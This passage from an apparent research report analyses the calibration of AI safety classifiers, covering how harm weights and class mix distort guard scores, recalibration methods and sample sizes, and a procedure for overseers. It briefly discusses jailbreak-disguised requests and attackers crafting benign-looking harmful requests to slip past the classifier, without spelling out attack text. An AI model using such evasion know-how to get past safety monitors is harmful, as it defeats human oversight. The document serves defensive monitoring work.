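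Part of the spread may come from the mix of harmful and benign items. Two of the benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a guard that rated every request as almost certainly unsafe would have an ECE near zero on them. Contextual calibration, one of the corrections that Liu and colleagues tried, illustrates this. It gives the guard an empty input, here a single space, and corrects every score for the guard's bias toward either label. WildGuard gave the space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of harm by about 200 for every request. By the shift formula, a harm weight of 200 would do the same.

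| Requests | Share harmful | WildGuard's ECE | ECE with odds of harm × 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 19.8% | 39.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 33.8% | 58.7% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 19.7% | 18.6% |
| XSTest | 44% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| Aegis | 65% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| HarmBench | 100% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

The average error rose to 24.1%, but it fell almost to zero on the two sets without benign requests. An evaluator who had only those two sets would conclude that multiplying the odds by 200 improves calibration.

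Liu and colleagues also tested requests disguised by jailbreak attacks, which rewrite a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 8.8% on plain HarmBench requests and 46.2% on the disguised ones. The guard and its training were the same in both tests, so the change in inputs is the more likely cause of the higher error. A harm weight would tend to reduce the error on harmful requests because it raises their scores.

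WildGuard's ECE on the disguised requests was 34.9%, despite an F1 of 92.8%. Liu and colleagues present this as a warning that a guard can classify well and still report unreliable probabilities. But the two figures are hard to reconcile. An F1 of 92.8% means at most 13.4% of the predicted labels were wrong, and overconfidence alone cannot make ECE larger than the error rate. Either WildGuard was badly underconfident on many requests it classified correctly, which would be unlike its behaviour elsewhere, or the two figures were calculated using different labels.

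Calibration also seemed to depend on which language model wrote the answer. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala. But each of these subsets had only 33 to 69 answers, and dividing so few answers into 15 bins inflates ECE by chance alone.

### Opposite errors on identical items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared guards with general-purpose models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety datasets. About half of the items are harmful. The six general-purpose models are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far less capable than today's best. Each chose between option A, which flags the content, and option B, which does not.

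Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. Its ECE was 0.368 overall, but 0.030 on the harmful items alone and 0.730 on the benign ones, because it was highly confident on both kinds. That confidence was about right for the harmful items, which it classified with 92% accuracy, but on the benign items its average confidence was about 0.88 and its accuracy only 15%. OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of the harmful items, had the reverse pattern, with an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones.

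These separate figures indicate which way a model errs, but they are not a fair test of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would fail it. In the running example of 10,000 conversations, classifier A has an overall ECE of zero, but its ECE is 0.58 on the 100 harmful conversations and 0.006 on the 9,900 benign ones. For example, A gives group 3 a score of 0.06, which is a confidence of 0.94 in "safe", and that label is wrong for all 15 harmful conversations in the group.

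Much of Llama's pattern of false alarms came from the answer format, although it resembles the effect of a large harm weight. When Hu swapped the answer letters so that A meant "do not flag", Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Llama is also a general-purpose model, not a trained safety classifier.

Hu also recalibrated the six models by temperature scaling, which divides every item's log-odds by one fitted number. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and no decision changed. The fitted numbers ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and values above 1 mean the original scores were too close to 0 and 1. A harm weight instead moves every score in the same direction. The original scores could also have been shifted this way, since temperature scaling can lower ECE without removing a shift. Llama's ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.118 although it still flagged 85% of benign items, because scaling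 brought its confidence closer to its overall accuracy of 54%.

Temperature scaling helped much less in Liu and colleagues' audit than in Hu's study. Liu and colleagues fitted it on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks, whereas Hu fitted and tested it on two halves of the same pool of items. In the audit, WildGuard's average ECE on requests fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's average ECE on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

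The confidence ratings the models generated, from 1 to 10, were better calibrated than their token probabilities in all six cases. But the token probabilities were better at picking out the models' errors, so they would be more useful to a review team. OpenAI's interface does not show token probabilities for gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model that Hu tested for reference, so an outside auditor of that model can only use the confidence ratings.

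The four dedicated guards had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.076 and 0.178 on six of the datasets, compared with an average of 0.205 for the general-purpose models. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, and both raised false alarms on fewer than 5% of the benign ones. Weighting by harm severity would have the opposite effect, causing fewer misses and more false alarms. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which better explains its misses. It missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, whose labels cover 14 types. A guard can be calibrated for its own policy and still look badly calibrated when an auditor applies a broader one.

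### Thirteen guards, and scores of zero or one

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen guards on seven datasets. Average ECE ranged from 8.75% for the paper's own LLaDA-Guard to 25.77% for Granite Guardian 2B. The next table compares the paper's results for three guards with those of the other two audits.

| Guard | Liu and colleagues, requests | Liu and colleagues, answers | Hu | Lek and colleagues |
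|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 16.1% | 24.0% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | – | – | 17.8% | 11.9% |

WildGuard is better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 in two of these audits and worse in the third. The choice of datasets explains some of the disagreement, but the results differ even on the same dataset. For WildGuard on OpenAI Moderation, Liu and colleagues found an ECE of 33.8%, and Lek and colleagues found 20.6%. Details such as the prompt template or the handling of long texts might account for this gap, which is as large as many of the differences between guards.

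Unlike the other guards, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and estimates how likely those words are if the text is unsafe and if it is safe. It uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods as the log-odds of harm. Lek and colleagues argue that ordinary guards become overconfident because their training concentrates on a single verdict word. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the guards also differ in their base models and training data. Running LLaDA-Guard as an ordinary guard that predicts the label would be a closer test. They did run that version, but they report only its ranking and F1, not its calibration.

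They also found that many guards respond to the request when they should be classifying the answer. Qwen3Guard labeled the same harmless answer unsafe 42 percentage points more often after an unsafe request than after a safe one, compared with 6 points for LLaDA-Guard. This error changes with the request, so no fixed correction to the odds would remove it.

Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict can also give scores that are almost all zero or one. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that this was true of 99.8% of the scores from GuardReasoner-VL, a reasoning guard for text and images. When Na limited false alarms to 1%, the guard's recall fell to about a tenth of its original level.

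A likely reason is that the guard computes the probability after writing its reasoning, which has usually determined the verdict by then. The score therefore measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning rather than how likely the item is to be harmful. Averaging over several attempts would probably not have helped much. When Na had the guard reason again from scratch, the verdict changed for only 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of images, and guards of this quality are wrong more often than that.

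Na's own ResponseGuard gives a score without written reasoning. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, which a single fitted temperature reduced to 1.5%. ResponseGuard and the reasoning guard were trained on the same 123,093 examples, so the share of harmful examples does not explain their difference in calibration, though their base models and training objectives differ. Dividing the odds by a harm weight could not correct the reasoning guard's saturated scores.

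### How a balanced benchmark misstates calibration

Hu balanced the benchmark so that a model could not look strong by flagging everything. That makes sense for comparing error rates, but it distorts calibration if harmful items are rare in real traffic. Suppose an evaluator builds a balanced benchmark from the running example, using all 100 harmful conversations and 100 random benign ones. Group 2 contributes 6 harmful conversations and, on average, 6 benign ones. Classifier A scores them all at 0.01, which is correct for the original traffic, but about half of them are harmful in the benchmark.

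The table compares A with two classifiers that differ from it only in their harm weights. It assumes that the weights produced their full shift. ECE here uses the probability of harm, with one bin per group.

| Classifier | ECE on the balanced benchmark | ECE at 1% prevalence | Sum of scores for 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no weight | 0.287 | 0 | 100 |
| Weight of 20 | 0.096 | 0.046 | 557 |
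| Weight of 99 | 0 | 0.137 | 1,475 |

The benchmark ranks the three classifiers in exactly the wrong order. With a weight of 99, a classifier is perfectly calibrated for a test set that is half harmful, but in real traffic it would overstate the number of harmful conversations almost fifteenfold. A low ECE on a balanced benchmark is therefore no evidence that a classifier's developer left out harm weights.

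The same problem can arise without severity weighting. LLaDA-Guard converts likelihoods to a probability by assuming that harmful and benign texts are equally common, and half of its 40,000 training examples are harmful. If it were perfectly calibrated for that mix, an overseer whose traffic is 1% harmful would have to divide the classifier's odds by 99, so a score of 0.9 would mean about an 8% probability of harm.

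That correction is unlikely to be exact, because the benign prompts in benchmarks such as XSTest are deliberately written to resemble harmful ones. To measure a guard's calibration on real traffic, an auditor needs a labelled sample of that traffic.

The models' default decisions to flag or not are also poor. Hu uses these decisions to calculate which model would have the lowest expected loss at various prevalences of harmful items. When 1% of items are harmful and a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected loss of the models, at about 0.15 per item. Flagging nothing would reduce that to 0.10.

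### Separating harm weights from other causes

The calibration intercept and slope used in the medical studies would help distinguish a harm weight, which changes the intercept, from overconfidence, which lowers the slope. None of these audits reports either number. They mostly use ECE computed from confidence in the predicted label, which can miss a uniform overstatement of harm. Hu has released the scores for every item, so other researchers could fit both numbers without rerunning the models.

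Even a large intercept would not prove that a developer used a harm weight. On traffic that is 1% harmful, training without weights on data that is half harmful gives the same expected intercept, about −4.6, as using a weight of 99. To attribute miscalibration to a weight, a developer would have to train the same guard at least twice on the same data, changing only the weight, and test each version on the same traffic.

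### Weights that developers disclose

Some recent papers on safety classifiers do disclose the weights they use in training. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) comes close to the experiment an auditor would want. Only 3.6% of its training pairs of requests and answers are harmful, so the researchers fine-tuned five classifiers with an unweighted loss, a weighted loss, focal loss and three kinds of resampling. Oversampling and undersampling both raised the harmful share to 20%. This should multiply the predicted odds of harm by about 6.7, so a score of 0.5 would mean about a 13% probability of harm.

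They then kept whichever method worked best for each classifier on held-out data, so the same score could mean different probabilities in different classifiers. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking, and precision, recall and F1 at the threshold that gives the best F1. All four would stay the same if the odds behind every score were multiplied by 6.7, because the ranking would not change and the threshold would move with the scores. The comparison can therefore show which method detects more harm, but not how each method affects the probabilities.

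*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) describes a 2.3-million-parameter probe for detecting harm across several turns of a conversation. Harmful conversations are weighted by the total weight of the benign training examples divided by that of the harmful ones, so the two classes count equally. Some auxiliary examples start with a weight of only 0.25. To undo the shift that this class weighting causes in the probe's predicted probabilities, an overseer would need the weighted totals, because the raw numbers of harmful and benign conversations could give the wrong correction factor.

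*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) varies a different kind of weight. It fine-tunes Qwen3Guard with a penalty for moving scores on harmless examples away from the original guard's scores. As the penalty's weight varied from 0.3 to 10, false alarms on XSTest stayed between 3.6% and 4.4%, and recall changed by at most four percentage points. The paper compares guards at thresholds that give each one 1% false alarms on ordinary chat logs, so this comparison cannot detect a uniform shift in the log-odds either.

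*SafeVision* (2025), an image guard, puts more weight on the words that state the verdict than on those that explain it. If the weight is the same for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, it should not change the best score, for the same reason that weights that depend only on the input do not.

None of these four papers describes weighting harmful examples by severity. BingoGuard grades severity but does not use it to weight its loss. There is therefore little direct public evidence about how severity weights affect the calibration of a working safety classifier.

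### Training on estimated probabilities

A developer can also replace the hard labels, harmful or benign, with estimated probabilities. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers that a language model has only begun to write. After the first 5 to 15 tokens, the model finishes the answer 16 times, and a judge model labels each version. If the judge labels 4 of the 16 harmful, the training target is 0.25. The classifier learns to predict this target with ordinary log loss.

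Averaging several labels for each example reduces noise without changing the score that minimises expected log loss. Log loss is linear in the label, so the expected loss depends only on the expected label. If the true probability is 0.25, a single label has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the average of 16 labels has a standard deviation of 0.11. A network that memorises its training set would also memorise a value near 0.25 for this example instead of 0 or 1.

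For the same reason, the effect of a harm weight should not fade as it can with hard labels. A weight of 20 would raise the score that minimizes the loss on this example from 0.25 to 0.87, even for a network that can fit every target perfectly. ProbGuard's loss has no harm weight, so this is still a prediction.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard after ten tokens, on nine combinations of three language models and three datasets. Its ECE averaged 3.7%. The best of 13 other methods, a version of Qwen3Guard that monitors answers as a model writes them, averaged 13.1%. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations and the lowest ECE in eight.

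ProbGuard reads the probabilities of the 50 likeliest tokens at each step, not just the tokens the model chose. This unusual input was probably not the main reason for its good calibration, because a guard with the same training targets but ordinary tokens as input had an ECE of 1.8% on one of the nine combinations, compared with 2.5% for ProbGuard. However, Huang and colleagues did not train a version on hard labels, so their results don't isolate the benefit of training on estimated probabilities. Many of the other methods also had a harder task, since their developers had built them to judge existing text rather than forecast how an answer would end.

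Huang and colleagues measured ProbGuard's calibration against the share of possible endings that their own judge model called unsafe, so the targets include the judge's errors. On one dataset, the judge wrongly called 5.8% of harmless answers unsafe. At that error rate, if 1% of the possible endings were harmful, the judge would put the share at about 6.7% on average. A guard that predicted 6.7% would have an ECE near zero by the judge's labels, but it would overstate the risk almost sevenfold. All 3,000 of ProbGuard's training requests were harmful, so errors at such low probabilities may have mattered little in these tests. They would matter much more in ordinary traffic, where an overseer worried about severe harms might set a threshold below 5%.

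*UniGuard* (2026) keeps hard labels and adds a term to the training loss that penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence. It estimates how reliable a verdict is by using several differently formatted versions of the same case. This could help with a guard whose scores depend on formatting, but agreement between versions doesn't show that the verdict is correct, because a guard can make the same mistake on all of them.

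## Recovering probabilities from a weighted classifier

A developer can often recover probabilities from a harm-weighted classifier without retraining it by mapping each score q to a corrected score. The common mappings are easiest to write in terms of the score's log-odds, ℓ = ln(q/(1−q)). More flexible mappings need more labelled examples to fit.

| Method | Corrected log-odds | Labelled data needed |
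|---|---|---|
| Known weight | ℓ − ln w | none |
| Fitted offset | ℓ + a | dozens of harmful examples |
| Platt scaling | a + bℓ | a hundred or more |
| Isotonic regression | any rising step function of ℓ | thousands |
| Offset for each harm category | ℓ + a_k | dozens in every category |

None of these methods can rescue scores that are nearly all zero or one, like those of some reasoning guards.

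### Using the known weight or fitting one offset

Subtracting ln w needs no labels, but without them the developer will not notice if the weight has faded or the classifier is overconfident.

With a sample of labelled traffic, the developer can measure the shift by picking the offset a that gives the lowest log loss. This offset also makes the corrected scores add up to the number of harmful examples in the sample. If a weight of 20 took full effect, a will be about −3.0. If the effect has partly faded and only multiplies the odds by 5, a will be about −1.6, and if it has faded completely, a will be about 0. *Validation of a Bayesian Learning Model* (2023) tested this kind of correction on predictions of cannabis use disorder. It fitted the offset on half of each of two patient groups and applied it to the other half. The ratio of expected to observed cases after correction was 0.99 in both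 groups.

As in the medical experiments, an offset cannot correct scores that are too spread out or too close together.

Estimating the offset without labels is risky. Liu and colleagues tried batch calibration, which divides the probability of each label by its average over a batch of traffic and then rescales. This pulls the batch towards an even split between harmful and benign. On HarmBench, where every request is harmful, it raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.3% to 30.6%. In the running example of 10,000 conversations, the calibrated classifier A has an average score of 0.01, so batch calibration would multiply the odds of harm it assigns by 99.

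### Why temperature scaling cannot undo a harm weight

A harm weight adds a constant to every item's log-odds, while temperature scaling divides them by a single number, T. So in the running example, the developer would need a different temperature for each group to undo a weight of 20.

| True probability | True log-odds | Log-odds with weight 20 | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −3.91 | 0.57 |
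| 0.01 | −4.60 | −1.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.06 | −2.75 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | 2.15 | −2.5 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 4.38 | 3.2 |

Two of these temperatures are negative, which would reverse the ranking. A positive temperature never moves a score across 0.5, so it cannot lower group 3's score from 0.56 to 0.06.

The single temperature with the lowest log loss on this traffic is about 0.73. It improves the scores of groups 1 and 2 by lowering them to 0.005 and 0.10. But it raises group 4 from 0.90 to 0.95, although the true probability is 0.30, and group 5 from 0.988 to 0.998, although the true probability is 0.80. After scaling, the scores add up to about 393 harmful conversations, down from 557, but the true number is 100.

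Image classifiers have the same weakness. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) reports that after temperature scaling, the average prediction for each class could still differ systematically from the class's true share. Adding a constant for each class reduced this bias significantly. With two classes, this method is the same as Platt scaling.

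Hu concludes that a deployment can obtain calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on held-out data. This works for a classifier that is only overconfident, but not for one with a harm weight. One temperature may not be enough even for guards with no known harm weight. When Liu and colleagues fitted one on 100 examples from the same source as the test data, Llama Guard 3's ECE on WildGuardMix requests fell only from 20.5% to 16.4%.

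### Fitting a slope or a curve

Platt scaling fits both an offset and a slope, so it can correct a harm weight and overconfidence together. Suppose a classifier doubles the true log-odds, and a harm weight of 20 then adds ln 20, or about 3.0. Group 3, with a true probability of 0.06, scores 0.075, and group 4, with a true probability of 0.30, scores 0.79. Subtracting ln 20 from the log-odds gives probabilities of 0.004 and 0.16, which are both too low. Platt scaling with offset a = −1.5 and slope b = 0.5 returns the true values.

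Many implementations of Platt scaling use the score q as the input instead of its log-odds ℓ. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that this version cannot correct a model that perfectly fits an undersampled training set. A straight line in q cannot reproduce the constant shift in log-odds. Using ℓ as the input solves the problem.

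Beta calibration, which Silva Filho and colleagues describe, fits three numbers, a, b and c, and sets the corrected log-odds to a ln q − b ln(1−q) + c. Setting a = b = 1 and c = −ln w gives the known-weight correction. Requiring only that a = b gives Platt scaling on the log-odds. Letting a and b differ allows the correction to treat scores near 0 differently from scores near 1.

Isotonic regression picks the rising step function with the smallest total squared difference from the labels. It can correct any distortion that preserves the ranking, but it needs a lot of data. Every score below that of the lowest-scoring harmful example gets a probability of exactly zero. A random sample of 2,500 conversations from the running example has about a one in ten chance of including no harmful conversations from group 1. Isotonic regression would then assign zero risk to 90% of the traffic.

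Phelps and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with known probabilities. About 2% of the items were positive, and each fitted method learned from 100,000 labelled items. The table shows the root mean squared error of the corrected probabilities, in percentage points, for models that had different faults before correction.

| Fault in the model, apart from undersampling | Known rate | Platt on q | Platt on log-odds | Smooth curve on log-odds | Isotonic |
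|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Scores too close to 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Scores too close to 0 and 1 | 5.69 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Random errors | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The known-rate correction, which is equivalent to dividing the odds by a known weight, is perfect when the model has no other fault. When scores are too close to 0 and 1, it is by far the worst method, with an error more than twice the average probability. Such overconfidence is common in neural networks, which is a strong reason to check the formula against labels. Isotonic regression has the same error in the first three rows because it uses only the ranking of the scores, which doesn't change between them. Even with about 2,000 positive items, it does worse than Platt scaling on the log-odds in every row.

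### Calibrating each harm category

If harm weights differ between categories, the developer can fit a separate offset a_k for each category k to avoid the errors of a pooled correction. In the earlier example, where a mild item and a severe item both scored 0.72, an offset of 0 for the mild item and −3.9 for the severe item would recover their true probabilities of 0.72 and 0.05.

Benign items need category labels too, because the offset for weapons has to be fitted on both harmless and harmful questions about weapons. If severity also varies within a category, that category's scores can still mix probability with severity.

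*Probability Calibration Trees* (Leathart, Frank and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that automatically chooses between separate and shared corrections. It splits the data by its input features, fits a version of Platt scaling in each part, and removes any split that does not reduce the error. If no split helps, it uses a single correction for all the data. On 32 public datasets, it had a lower error on average than global Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

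The method keeps splitting until a part has fewer than 15 examples. A safety team would have to change that threshold, because at a prevalence of 1%, 15 random conversations contain 0.15 harmful ones on average.

### Temperature scaling in a study of cyberbullying

*Harm-Asymmetric Selective Moderation*, a 2026 conference manuscript by Mathur, Chakraborty and colleagues, combines class-weighted training, temperature scaling and harm-based thresholds. It does not seem to have been published. Its classifier, a 125-million-parameter language model, sorts posts into five kinds of cyberbullying. The classifier has no benign class, so its scores are not probabilities of harm.

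The training weights reflect how rare each category is, from 0.79 for slut shaming to 1.41 for cyberstalking. Harm severity affects only the confidence thresholds. The system acts without human review only if its confidence is at least 0.995 for revenge porn or cyberstalking, or at least 0.97 for slut shaming.

The only calibration result in the manuscript is the fitted temperature of 1.1436, which suggests that the model was slightly overconfident on the 304 validation posts. The temperature does not show whether the scaled scores are calibrated, and the manuscript reports no ECE or reliability diagram. The system correctly classified 206 of the 207 test posts it handled automatically. The 95% interval for that accuracy, 97.2% to 99.9%, is too wide to verify a threshold of 0.995.

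Temperature scaling probably also failed to remove a shift in the odds between categories. Mathur and colleagues computed the weights from real posts, but 86% of the training posts were synthetic, and cyberstalking was already common in the synthetic posts. If the synthetic posts resemble real ones, the weights and the changed mix of categories together multiply the odds of cyberstalking relative to slut shaming by about 4.4. A post with a 20% chance of being cyberstalking and an 80% chance of being slut shaming would then score 52% for cyberstalking. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by 1.1436, would leave that score at 52%.

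The manuscript's main result is a 61% reduction in harm-weighted errors compared with a single threshold for all categories. But the new policy sent 41% of posts to human reviewers, while the single threshold sent 13%. At the same review rate, the reduction is about 13%, from eight weighted errors to seven.

### How many labelled examples a correction needs

Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give a formula for the uncertainty of a fitted offset. Its variance is about

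1 / Σ p(1−p)

where the sum runs over the labelled examples. Since p(1−p) is never more than p, the sum cannot exceed the expected number of harmful examples. The standard error is therefore at least 1/√n, where n is that number. With 25 harmful examples it is at least 0.2. A 95% interval extends 0.39 either way on the log-odds scale, so the odds are uncertain by a factor of at least e^0.39, or about 1.5, in each direction.

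| Harmful examples | Conversations labelled at 1% prevalence | Smallest possible factor | Factor in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With 25 harmful examples, the corrected score for group 3 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.10. The overseer's action threshold of 0.048 falls inside that range, so the system might stop blocking the group by mistake.

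Medical researchers usually ask for more data. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 positive cases and ideally 200 or more. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) treats such numbers as a starting point. It shows what can go wrong with fewer by repeatedly simulating 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, with a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated risk ranged from about 0% to 30%.

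Small samples can also make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated. In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026), a measure of average calibration error fell from 13.0 to 4.4 per thousand as the test sample grew, although the model stayed the same. With 500 patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 12.0.

These limits matter most for the rarest and most severe harms, which tend to have the largest weights and the fewest labels. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon. A random sample would need about 2.5 million conversations to include 25 such requests. With only four such requests, the odds are uncertain by a factor of at least 2.7.

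With four examples, the developer can still tell whether the weight took effect at all, but not whether it multiplied the odds by 100 or by 50. The full shift would be detectable because it is 4.6 on the log-odds scale, or seven to nine standard errors. The developer could borrow the offset from a more common category, but this is risky. A network may memorise a dozen weapons examples more easily than thousands of insults, and the weight's effect would then fade more for weapons.

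With no harmful examples, the fitted offset goes to minus infinity and every probability becomes zero. Platt's original method, as Leathart and colleagues describe it, avoids this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with (N₊+1)/(N₊+2) and 1/(N₋+2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of harmful and benign examples. With 1,000 benign examples and no harmful ones, the corrected scores add up to about 1. This total is a safer default than zero, but it comes from the formula rather than from evidence about the harm.

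Labelling high scores first saves a lot of work. In the running example, labelling only the 400 conversations in groups 3, 4 and 5 leaves the odds uncertain by a factor of 1.35, compared with 1.29 for labelling all 10,000. However, this assumes that the same offset applies to low scores, and it leaves any harmful conversations among them unchecked.

### When prevalence changes

A corrected score can become wrong later if harmful requests become more or less common. Let π be the prevalence in the traffic used for recalibration and π′ the new prevalence. If harmful and benign items each look the same as before, the class-mix correction of Saerens and colleagues gives

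new odds = old odds × [π′/(1−π′)] / [π/(1−π)]

When prevalence rises from 1% to 3%, each group's odds are multiplied by about 3.1. This raises group 3's probability from 0.06 to 0.16 and group 2's from 0.01 to 0.03.

If the overseer doesn't know the new prevalence, they can estimate it from unlabelled traffic with another method from Saerens and colleagues. The overseer averages the corrected scores on the new traffic, uses the average as a new guess for π′, updates the scores with the formula and repeats. In this example, the successive estimates are 1.8%, 2.4% and 2.7%, and they eventually settle at 3%.

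This method works only with calibrated scores. With a weight of 20, the scores in the running example average 5.6% when prevalence is still 1%, so using them would falsely indicate a rise in prevalence. Alexandari and colleagues therefore first apply calibration that includes an offset. They also set π to the average calibrated score on held-out data instead of the observed share of positive labels, which makes the method less sensitive to any remaining bias.

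### When people try to evade the classifier

The prevalence formula fails if attackers learn to write harmful requests that look benign. Suppose they add 60 harmful conversations that the classifier cannot distinguish from group 1. The true frequency of harm in that group rises from 0.001 to about 0.008. New labels would let the developer correct the group's score, but the corrected score would still be far below the action threshold, so the system would allow all 60. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would block everything, so the developer needs a classifier that can recognise the attack.

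Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 46.2% in Liu and colleagues' tests on requests disguised by jailbreak attacks. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 44.5%. Contextual calibration lowered it to 36.3%, probably because raising every score helps on a test set of harmful requests.

### When only flagged items have labels

Moderators usually review what the classifier flags, so labels for allowed conversations are scarce. Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias, because doctors order definitive tests mostly for patients who already seem ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the research on verification bias back to Begg and Greenes in 1983.

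The effect on calibration depends on how items are chosen for labelling. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated several cases with a perfectly calibrated model. When the chance of an item being labelled depended only on the model's inputs, the calibration plot stayed correct, although it had less data in some places. When that chance depended on the label itself, the model looked miscalibrated. A team that labels everything scoring above 0.5 can therefore trust its calibration plot in that range but has no data on calibration at lower scores.

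User reports are more troublesome because people mostly report harmful conversations. If reviewers label every harmful conversation but only a tenth of the benign ones, the odds of harm in their sample are ten times too high. Fitting an offset to that sample has the same effect as adding a harm weight of 10.

Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a random share of the model's alerts, so that some cases it would have removed still get labels, and weighting each of those cases by one over its chance of selection. A safety team can do the equivalent by reviewing a random share of allowed conversations. In the running example, the system allows 9,600 conversations, of which 15 are harmful. A 2% sample has 192 conversations. About three times in four, none of them would be harmful, and the estimated number of misses would be 0. Otherwise the estimate would be at least 50, because each sampled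 conversation counts as 50. A 20% sample would contain three harmful conversations on average.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) similarly recommends checking both flagged and unflagged records when auditing AI-generated labels for job advertisements. In one case, a pilot of 400 records found only four misses, which was too few to draw a conclusion.

### A procedure for overseers

1. Record every harm weight, the class mix in the training data and any other reweighting, such as focal loss. Log the unrounded log-odds of each score.
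2. Subtract ln w, separately for each category if the weights differ, and treat the results as provisional.
3. Label a sample of real traffic. Include many high scores and a random share of allowed conversations, and record each item's chance of selection. Reviewers should not see the scores. If they disagree, keep all their labels, since *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) cites an argument that ECE is unsound in such cases.
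4. Fit an offset to the raw log-odds and compare it with −ln w. If the two clearly differ, use the fitted offset. Add a slope if there are at least 100 harmful examples, and fit separate offsets for categories that have enough labels.
5. Recheck the offset after any change to the model or the policy, and when the average score moves or a new kind of attack appears.
6. Test the corrected scores near the action threshold, using labels that played no part in the fit. For a threshold of 0.048, 500 conversations with scores close to that value should include about 24 harmful ones. The 95% interval for the rate is then about 2.9% to 6.6%, and labelling 2,000 would narrow it to about 3.8% to 5.7%. If the observed rate is clearly above 4.8%, the scores there are too low, and the system is probably allowing conversations that it should block.
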